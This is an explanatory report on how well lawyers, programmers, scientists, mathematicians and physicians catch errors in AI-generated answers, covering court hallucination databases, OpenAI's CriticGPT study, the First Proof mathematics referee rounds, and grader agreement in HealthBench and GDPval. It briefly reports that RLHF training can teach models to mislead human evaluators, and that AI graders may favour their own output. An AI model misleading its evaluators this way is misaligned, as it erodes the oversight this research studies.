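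Even a lawyer who checks a citator can miss an error. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old test. No court had overturned that case, and LexisNexis's own citator marked it with a positive symbol. A layperson who followed the news might have caught this error, but few overruled cases are so famous.

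To test the coding scheme, a fourth person graded a random sample of 48 responses using only the written criteria. This person's final verdict matched the original on 41 of the 48 (85.4%), for a kappa of 0.77. The agreement suggests that the criteria were clear. But the scheme counted a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true, so an answer that left out a crucial deadline could have passed.

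Graders probably agree less when they have no scoring guide. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without one. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', where 1 would mean complete agreement.

Graders who know that an AI wrote an answer may also judge it more harshly, as the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study seem to have done. Blind grading avoids this. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), six law reviews, the journals that American law students edit, let OpenAI's o3 model take their exam for prospective editors and graded its answers blind alongside the students' where feasible. The exam tests the format of legal citations, however, so the results are weak evidence of whether anyone can spot bad advice. Studies in which professors or practising lawyers grade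 legal advice blind seem to be rare.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had AI models attempt the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee found numerous legal and logical weaknesses in the answers. GPT-4o graded the same answers using the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it overlooked most of these weaknesses and gave one answer 90 points and another 85. Like GPT-4o, laypeople might mistakenly reward good style, but the study did not test any.

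### What can court cases show?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, most of them citations to cases that don't exist. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but a large minority were lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October 2026. Of 1,492 cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by that date. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that in a separate database, 81% of 295 Australian cases involved self-represented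 people.

These cases show that lawyers sometimes file material without checking it properly. The Manhattan lawyers sanctioned in 2023 even defended their citations when the court questioned them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, may explain why some lawyers never look up a citation even though they have the skill to catch the error.

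The database can't provide a hit rate, however, because it doesn't include errors that lawyers catch before filing. Suppose lawyers receive 10,000 AI answers with an invented case and catch 95% of them. The other 500 end up in court. If they receive only 1,000 such answers and catch half, 500 also end up in court. Nobody knows how many faulty answers lawyers receive, so the same count could reflect excellent or poor detection. The split between lawyers and self-represented people has the same problem. The 885 cases could mean that laypeople miss more errors, that they use AI more often without a paid research service, or both.

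To be documented, an error must also get past the person who files it and then be noticed by the court or the other side. This probably makes invented cases look more common than they are among all legal AI errors, since they are the easiest to prove. A judge who doesn't read a real case may never notice that a lawyer has misrepresented it. In an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*.

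The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that he largely credits better AI models and tools. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, but the count would fall either way. A fall in invented cases also doesn't mean that subtler errors are falling. Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

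### How could a study measure the gap?

Schneiders and colleagues have published all 18 of their questions with both sets of answers, so a pilot study could start with those 36 answers. A panel of specialist lawyers would first check every claim against the statutes and cases and agree on which answers were wrong. One lawyer's opinion would not be enough, because lawyers scored only 71% in a 2025 legal research test by Vals AI, while ChatGPT scored 80%, according to *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a blog post by the law firm DK Law.

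The main study would need several hundred answers from current models, all about the law of one country or state. Some would be correct, some would contain the models' own errors, and some would contain a planted error, with every row of the table above represented. The raters would be lawyers who practise in the relevant field, lawyers from other fields, and laypeople. Each would read one answer at a time without knowing who wrote it, say whether it was wrong, and mark the error or name what was missing. This would give each group a hit rate for every type of error and a false alarm rate on the correct answers.

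Half of each group, chosen at random, would work from the answer alone, while the other half could also use a citation lookup, a citator and the text of the law. If laypeople with these tools caught invented cases as often as lawyers did but still missed errors about deadlines, better tools would solve only the first problem. The panel should exclude questions on which the law is unsettled, because a lawyer who flags a confident answer to one may be right.

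## Do programmers notice when an AI answer about code is wrong?

Programmers often miss errors in AI answers, even though they can test many of these answers by running the code, an option doctors and lawyers don't have. Programmers failed to recognise 39% of wrong answers in one study and 51% of wrong statements about code in another.

### What running the code can catch

Both functions in this short Python answer are wrong. The first should create n empty lists, and the second should reverse the order of a list.

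```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n

def reverse_list(input_list):
    return input_list[:-1:]
```

The error in `reverse_list` is easy to miss by reading. Python programmers reverse a list with `[::-1]`, and the function uses the same characters with one colon out of place, which keeps the original order and drops the last item. Even a layperson could spot the mistake from a single test, because the function turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2 instead of 3, 2, 1.

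The obvious test doesn't reveal the error in `n_lists`. If someone asks for three empty lists, the function returns the same list three times. The output looks correct, but adding "milk" to one list adds it to all of them. To catch this, a programmer has to know how Python treats that line or think of adding something to one of the lists. Running code makes it less important to know the right answer, but a rater still has to know what to test.

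The code comes from a diagram in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024). In the diagram, a contractor deliberately adds the error in `n_lists`. The error in `reverse_list` is there before the edit and the diagram doesn't mark it, so it may be a mistake that nobody noticed when reading the code.

### Wrong answers to Stack Overflow questions

The best-known study of AI answers about programming is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the chatbot 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The questions varied in popularity and age, and included requests for explanations, instructions and help with bugs.

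Two of the researchers checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against the accepted answers on Stack Overflow, official documentation and tutorials. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained even one wrong term. The error rate was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed.

The table shows the kinds of errors in the wrong answers. Some answers had more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column is an assessment of what a rater could learn by running the code.

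| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | Example | What running the code could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Explaining the benefits of encapsulation to someone who asked how to use public and private access modifiers | Often nothing, because the code may work but answer a different question |
| Factual | 36% | Claiming that an existing function solves a problem when it doesn't | Sometimes the error, if the rater can recreate the problem |
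| Code | 28% | A loop that runs only while a number is both below 0 and above 10 | Usually a crash or a wrong result |
| Terminology | 12% | Describing Python code as Perl | Nothing |

Only 28% of the wrong answers had errors in the code itself, so a rater who just ran the code would have missed many of the others. One person asked why the file upload area on their website wasn't working. ChatGPT gave advice about things like file paths, while the accepted answer was to add an identifier to the upload field. That person could try ChatGPT's advice and see that it didn't help, but a rater who had only the question might need to rebuild the page to find out.

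Kabir and colleagues then had 12 programmers judge some of the answers. Seven were graduate students, four undergraduates and one a professional software engineer. All had been programming for at least three years. They had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. Participants could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

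Participants overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, for a hit rate of about 61%. The study collected only 56 ratings of ChatGPT answers, and perhaps 35 of those were of wrong answers, so the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The paper gives no false alarm rate. Participants recognised which of two answers came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, and some compared the two to decide which made more sense. Both probably made errors easier to catch than they would be for someone reading a single answer.

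Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. One participant said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That figure partly reflects ChatGPT's error rate. It answered 63% of the eight questions incorrectly, so most of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred would have been wrong if they had ignored correctness.

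### Reviewers who took 50 minutes

The participants in that study had only about two minutes per answer, which might explain why they missed so much. But the reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes per answer and still did worse than AI models at finding bugs. They were contractors from the group OpenAI paid to rate answers for training ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them.

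The study tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to comment on faults in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule. Other contractors then reviewed the code. Finally, contractors judged whether each review mentioned the planted bug, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review.

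Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers looked through the human reviews and gave three reasons for this, starting with the one they considered most important:

- People made fewer comments, and a short review is less likely to mention any particular bug.
- Reviewers sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works.
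- Some of the planted bugs were simply hard to find.

Because of the first reason, the comparison partly measures how much people wrote. A reviewer who found one serious bug and stopped would get no credit if the planted bug was a different one.

McAleese and colleagues also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, taken from answers that an earlier rater had scored poorly while pointing out a clear problem. These bugs were more natural than the planted ones, but also easier to find, because the set included only bugs that a person had already caught. The set therefore probably overstates how well people detect bugs.

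On these natural bugs, reviewers wrote more comprehensive reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. They could edit or delete the comments and add their own. They often deleted some but rarely added any. These assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs.

OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure comes from other contractors, who compared assisted and unassisted reviews and preferred the assisted one in 60.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't measure how many more bugs people caught.

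The critic also raised false alarms. One task asked for a function that opens files only from a folder called `/safedir`. GPT-4's code checked whether the path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir_private`. CriticGPT correctly flagged this, another bug that the obvious tests would miss. But it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, though the task had not asked for anything else. A reviewer has to work out which complaint matters. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the critic invented.

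Missed errors can end up in a model's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with its comments, and in 24% of these cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the comments, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the comments, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can make evaluators misjudge a model's answers more often.

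### Reading compared with running

OpenAI also tested how well programmers judge solutions without running any code. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of AI-written solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same group had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. They chose correctly less often as the problems got harder, and comments from an early AI critic made no significant difference.

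Running the competition's tests would have shown almost immediately whether each answer was correct, but only because somebody had already written them. Most people who ask a chatbot for code have no such tests. They may ask the model to write the tests too, but then they have to judge whether those are right.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) measured how well programmers judge assertions written by an LLM. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true when the program runs. For `reverse_list`, an assertion might state that the new list is as long as the old one. This would catch the misplaced colon, but it would miss a function that returned the list unchanged.

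In the experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions that a language model had written. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their balanced accuracy was about 62% and their d' about 0.62, which is better than chance, although the 49% alone looks like guessing. They were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as correct ones, so their confidence was little help in detecting their mistakes.

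In a controlled experiment, low-quality explanations in plain English reduced programmers' accuracy and increased their confidence. This fits what Kabir and colleagues' participants said about being persuaded by ChatGPT's explanations, though that evidence came from people's own accounts of why they made a mistake.

A wrong assertion can also fail on code that works, as faulty tests in some coding benchmarks do, so a programmer who trusts it could try to fix a function that was already correct.

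AI reviewers also seem to benefit from being able to run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI system that reviews changes to software. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run code and look through the whole project than when it saw only the changed lines. The researchers introduced both abilities together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from running the code. A similar experiment with people could randomly assign programmers to read an answer, run it, or run it with a good set of tests.

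### How much does experience help?

The effect of experience is uncertain. No experiment found so far has given beginners and experienced developers the same AI answers and reported how often each group caught wrong answers and how often it flagged correct ones as wrong.

Kabir and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with the topic of each question. They found no significant relationship between familiarity and overlooking errors, even though six of the 12 participants blamed their own lack of expertise for mistakes. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the study had too few judgements to rule out a large effect and included no complete beginners.

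Years of experience may also be a poor measure of the relevant knowledge. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study had used Python for years, but some didn't know the library an answer relied on.

Beginners have more basic difficulties. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) gave 32 students AI-written code to understand, and 13 reported library functions they didn't understand. One student was puzzled by `word[::-1]` because they had "never seen two colons used like that before". That student could not have noticed the misplaced colon in `reverse_list` by reading, although running the function would have revealed the problem. The study also found signs that students often assumed the code was correct.

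Experienced developers report checking AI-written code more often than less experienced people do. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed professionals, novices and non-developers about "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, while about 45% of novices said they often do. The only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than the other two groups to report giving up on fixing a program because they couldn't understand the code.

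The survey relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether people's checks found any errors. In Kabir and colleagues' study, all 12 participants tested part of at least one answer by running it, but overall they still overlooked about two in five errors.

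## Can scientists and mathematicians judge answers at the edge of their field?

Scientists and mathematicians can catch serious errors in research-level answers, especially those about their own work, but no study found so far has measured how many they miss. At the edge of a field there is often no answer key, so the specialist's verdict is the only ground truth available, and few other people could notice if it's wrong.

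### Scientists who questioned a model about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave their raters about as large an advantage as a rater can have by asking them to judge answers about their own papers. Ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three papers they had written and asked a model twelve questions about them. They then thought aloud as they read the answers for the first time. In the first part of each two-hour session they commented freely, and in the second they worked through a checklist of errors that the research team had found in 68 other answers.

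The team sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. The table lists some of the main patterns and how many of the ten scientists reported each one in each part of the session. The last column seems to count only scientists who hadn't already reported the error.

| Error | Commenting freely | Using the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Getting details wrong | 8 | 2 |
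| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstanding the question | 8 | 1 |
| Making up page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Making up citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists readily noticed errors of substance. One of them asked what a diffractive optic is. The model's answer was that it changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", which leaves out diffraction, the principle the device is named after. The same scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, and the answer described their properties and uses instead. Almost everything in that answer was true, so a reader who checked it sentence by sentence would have found little to correct.

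Some of the scientists designed their questions as tests. One combined an easy part with a very hard part, and another wrote deliberately misleading questions. All ten compared the answers with their papers, paying close attention to numbers, tables and equations. They also knew what a good answer had to contain before they read it, which makes omissions much easier to notice. One scientist worried that readers who didn't know a paper wouldn't realize the model had ignored an important section.

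But only one of the ten scientists set out to check the citations. Another noticed a false citation because it got their own name wrong. With the checklist, eight reported made-up citation details according to the paper's table, although its text names only five. The scientists were weakest at a check that requires almost no expertise, since anyone with access to a library catalogue could have found many of these errors.

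The study used Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small and now old model that the researchers could run on their own machines. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, and the ones they still make may be harder to spot. The researchers had no complete count of the errors in the answers, so they couldn't calculate what share of them participants caught. Participants always used the checklist second, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the answers.

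### Near-experts and specialists

It may also matter whether a rater works on the exact topic of a question or only in the same field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "deep research" systems, which search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. The test set, ScholarQA-CS2, contains computer science questions. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on whether it covers the necessary points, stays relevant and cites sources that support its claims.

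Four computer scientists first acted as near-experts, each choosing five questions from the test set in or near their own areas. The same four and a mathematician then acted as specialists, each writing five questions on subjects they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The raters read three reports for every question, scored them on criteria similar to the AI judge's and ranked them by overall preference. The researchers then checked how often the raters and the AI judge favoured the same report in a pair or both called it a tie.

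| Rater's verdict compared with the AI judge's overall score | Near-experts, 20 questions | Specialists, 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the scored criteria | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a specialist, which may be true, but the evidence is weak. Each set of three reports gives three pairs, so the AI judge agreed with near-experts on preference in 39 of 60 pairs and with specialists in 43 of 75, a difference that could easily be chance. There were only five raters, and they judged different questions in the two conditions. On one criterion, the relevance of passages to the question, specialists agreed with the AI judge more often than near-experts did (54.7% against 43.3%).

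The researchers couldn't get access to Elicit, one of the report-writing systems, for the specialists' questions, so they used another system. This slightly strengthens their conclusion, because Elicit's reports had caused much of the disagreement between people and the AI judge elsewhere in the study. Leaving them out should, if anything, have raised the specialists' agreement with the judge.

Even a reliable drop in agreement wouldn't show that specialists are more accurate. A specialist may disagree with a judge because the judge missed that a report left out a crucial method, or because the specialist marked down a sound report for ignoring their favourite approach. The study had no independent ground truth to tell these cases apart.

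The researchers also asked the raters to reconsider 151 passages on which they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance. The raters saw the judge's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and specialists kept their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while specialists tended to call the difference subjective.

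This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although the test seems to have treated the 151 decisions as independent when they came from at most five people. It's also unclear whether the near-experts were wrong to switch, because an explanation can teach someone why a passage matters or talk them out of a correct verdict. For example, OpenAI's trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after CriticGPT described a bug that didn't exist.

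Fifteen researchers in AI and language processing were stricter than the AI judge when asked specifically to check citations. They judged whether the cited sources fully supported 80 claims and agreed with the AI judge 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the human said the support was incomplete while the AI judge accepted it. Together with the NASA study, this suggests that when experts overlook bad citations, it is often because they aren't looking for them.

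### When the model is right more often than the rater

Scientists usually know more than a model about their own papers. On other questions the model may know more than they do, and then it's less clear how reliable their judgment of its answers is.

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 950 right. An expert working alone would get 800 of them right. The expert's mistakes are independent of the model's, and the expert flags every answer that differs from their own.

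| | Model's answer is wrong (50) | Model's answer is correct (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flags it | 40 | 190 |
| Expert accepts it | 10 | 760 |

The expert's hit rate is 80% and their false alarm rate is 20%, the same as in the first worked example. But only 40 of the 230 flagged answers, or about 17%, are wrong, so the model is usually right when the two disagree.

The flags are still useful, because about 17% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Someone who rechecked the 230 flagged answers would find 40 of the 50 errors. But treating the expert's verdicts as final would be a mistake. Replacing every flagged answer with the expert's own would cut accuracy from 95% to 80%, and a company that trained the model on these verdicts would penalise 190 correct answers and reward 10 wrong ones.

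The example also favors the expert, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the expert still got 800 questions right overall, but only half of the 50 that the model got wrong, they would catch 25 errors and about one in eight of their flags would be correct.

All of this assumes the expert can only compare the model's answer with their own. If the answer comes with reasons, the expert can check those instead, and may be able to judge an answer they couldn't have produced. Mathematics is the best place to look for this ability, since a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it.

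### Mathematicians as referees of AI proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, notes that for now a human expert has to assess the answers.

The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts judged only two of them correct. OpenAI also published attempts by a model it was still training. Its chief scientist said, based on expert feedback, that at least six were probably correct. Other mathematicians then identified possible gaps in at least one of those six.

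Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford and one of the organisers, described the difficulty in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A person who uses the vocabulary of an advanced field correctly probably understands the basics. A referee who assumes the same of an AI may skip the step in its proof that is wrong.

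For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Random animal names hid which system had written each solution. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

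Referees found it hardest to distinguish minor from major revisions. When they weren't sure about a gap, they had to ask themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician's fix without checking it. If so, the revisions were minor. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions proved routine steps in meticulous detail but covered the hardest ones too briefly. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that didn't contain the result. The detail would probably reassure a layperson, but a specialist knows which step should be difficult and can check it first.

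One of the problems shows the knowledge this takes. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist, without passing through itself. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and he had worked on it on and off for about four. For First Proof, he changed the problem so that the triangles in the strip could be stretched and squeezed in certain ways. His published theorem doesn't cover such strips.

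One system applied the theorem anyway. The referees rejected its solution, partly because the theorem didn't apply and the system was in effect assuming what it had to prove. A layperson who checked the citation would have found a real theorem about Möbius bands with the right number in it.

The other three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof. One copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels T, B, D and H, without citing his paper. Another cited the paper but credited a smooth construction to a mathematician whose version was less smooth than the argument required. The referees didn't fail the solutions for these faults, because they had instructions not to reject correct mathematics for bad citations. But recognising the faults took close knowledge of a small literature.

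The best evidence that experts can judge work they didn't produce comes from a problem about random processes. The mathematicians who contributed it had needed four to five weeks to solve it as a group, with some having the main idea and others knowing how to prove the necessary estimates. One AI system solved it by a different route, so the referees couldn't just compare its solution with the human one. They had to follow the new argument, and it impressed them.

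AI systems did better in the third round, which First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October. Thirty reviewers graded solutions from five systems, now scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil, which an academic team built on top of several commercial models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. The reviewers considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so readers still couldn't assume that a correct proof had correct references.

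The third round also gave negative marks for wrong solutions, to discourage systems from submitting uncertain ones. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted solutions to five problems and got three right. It solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra but gave referees fewer proofs to check.

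### How far can the referees be trusted?

First Proof treats the referees' verdicts as correct, so it can't show how often they are wrong. The organisers could estimate how often referees catch errors by adding a few proofs with known errors to the anonymous ones. This would also show whether referees miss more errors in fluent AI prose than in human writing.

Even the final counts are somewhat uncertain. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system's own paper, claims six correct solutions in the second round. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best result as "six or seven". First Proof's October announcement says ProofCouncil's nine were two more than before, which implies seven. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but a discrepancy of one problem in ten matters when the reported improvement is only two.

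Some answers are easier to judge than others. In the second round, one system tried to prove that a mathematical structure doesn't exist, but the contributors had already found one, so rejecting the solution took little judgement. It is much harder to be sure that a long proof of a true statement has no gap.

Careful experts often say how sure they are. ProofCouncil produced a solution to an open problem submitted by one of its own developers, and three outside specialists judged the result new and the argument "likely correct". That was a reasonable first verdict, but recording it as a simple yes would have hidden that the checking wasn't finished. The developer and the specialists later verified most of the proof while preparing it for publication.

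An expert's first impression is less reliable than a completed check. The contributors of another First Proof problem had defined a new kind of geometric object and spent two or three hours trying to prove that it always had a certain property. Then they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Their guess was wrong even though they knew more about the object than anyone else.

A formal proof is even more reliable, because it is written in a language such as Lean that a computer can check, and a gap hidden behind "standard arguments" won't pass. First Proof asked for ordinary written proofs, so human readers had to judge whether they were correct. But even a formal proof can prove the wrong statement. A formal proof of Schwartz's original theorem would pass the computer's check but wouldn't solve the problem he set for First Proof.

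For written proofs, the main limit may become the number of people qualified to check them. Scientific American warns that a flood of subtly wrong AI proofs could soon overwhelm those people. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten problems cost $36 in total, while grading the five systems took thirty specialists two days.

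## How often do experts agree with each other and with the truth?

In two large OpenAI projects, experts who judged the same AI work agreed 70% to 80% of the time. This agreement rate limits how accurate the experts can be on average, but they can agree and still be wrong. Checking experts against an answer key measures their accuracy only if the key is right, and audits of several well-known AI tests have found errors in a sizeable share of the questions.

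### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the first happens with probability p × p and the second with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The probability a that they agree is therefore

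a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = ½[1 + √(2a − 1)], so 70% agreement fits an accuracy of about 82%.

| Accuracy of each rater | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 52% | 58% | 68% | 82% | 90.5% |

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time still disagree on almost one question in five. Two who are each right 60% of the time agree barely more often than two who are guessing. Agreement on 70% of questions could mean that both raters are right 82% of the time or that both are right only 18% of the time, and their agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

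If the raters have different accuracies, p and q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Experts' mistakes are probably not independent, since they learn from the same textbooks and find the same questions hard. If two raters each misjudge 200 of 1,000 answers and their mistakes are independent, they both misjudge about 40 answers and agree on about 68% of the total. If they share 150 mistakes instead, they agree on 90%. Each is still right on only 80% of the answers, but the formula that assumes independent mistakes would put their accuracy at about 95%.

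When two raters give opposite verdicts on a question with a right answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of questions, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. This limit holds even if their errors aren't independent.

### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Each comes with a rubric, a list of things that physicians think a good answer should contain or avoid. For example, an answer might gain 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

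An AI model grades the answers in HealthBench, so OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' verdicts, 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Physicians grading the same case disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Since 94% of cases had exactly two graders, a pair of physicians agreed roughly 78% of the time.

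The formula would convert this level of agreement into an accuracy of about 87%, which is probably too high. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two people who chose "met" at random that often, without reading anything, would agree on 65% of cases, and the formula would put their accuracy at 77%. This happens because the formula assumes that raters recognise both kinds of answer equally well. The physicians' kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance, is a little under 0.4. The upper limit still applies, though, so their average accuracy was at most about 89% if every case had a right verdict.

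The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 of the graded examples. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though one is much more common. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

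A model can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other because a comparison between two physicians includes both people's random mistakes, while a comparison with a consistent grader includes only one person's. If physicians were right 87% of the time and made independent mistakes, a perfect grader would agree with them 87% of the time, but they would agree with each other only 77% of the time. GPT-4.1's result could mean that it is slightly more accurate than a typical physician, or that it has learned the mistakes that physicians share.

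OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which a model must reply to a clinician, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case. Using OpenAI's results, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that physicians' own answers earned only 43.7% of the available points, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4. The physicians' low score is also a kind of disagreement among physicians, because either those who wrote the answers left out things that matter or those who wrote the rubrics included more than a good answer needs.

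The choice of automatic grader also affects the scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for TietAI, tested the company's own system. It scored 62.7% when GPT-5.4 graded it and 65.9% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

### Professionals in GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI recruited other people from the same occupations to grade the work. The graders read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

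Human graders who compared a model's work with a professional's agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. Both figures count two matching verdicts as full agreement, opposite preferences as no agreement, and a tie paired with a preference as half agreement.

Half credit for ties inflates these figures a little. Two graders who picked at random, with each of the three verdicts equally likely, would have 56% agreement.

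If one piece of work were always objectively better, and ties were rare enough to ignore, 70.8% agreement would mean that the experts were right about 82% of the time. The automatic grader would then be right about 74% of the time, so a 5-point gap in agreement would correspond to an 8-point gap in accuracy. But the graders also considered style, format and appearance, about which two good professionals can reasonably differ.

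The automatic grader agreed less with people on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Human graders agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, human graders may therefore agree with each other less, even if they are just as careful.

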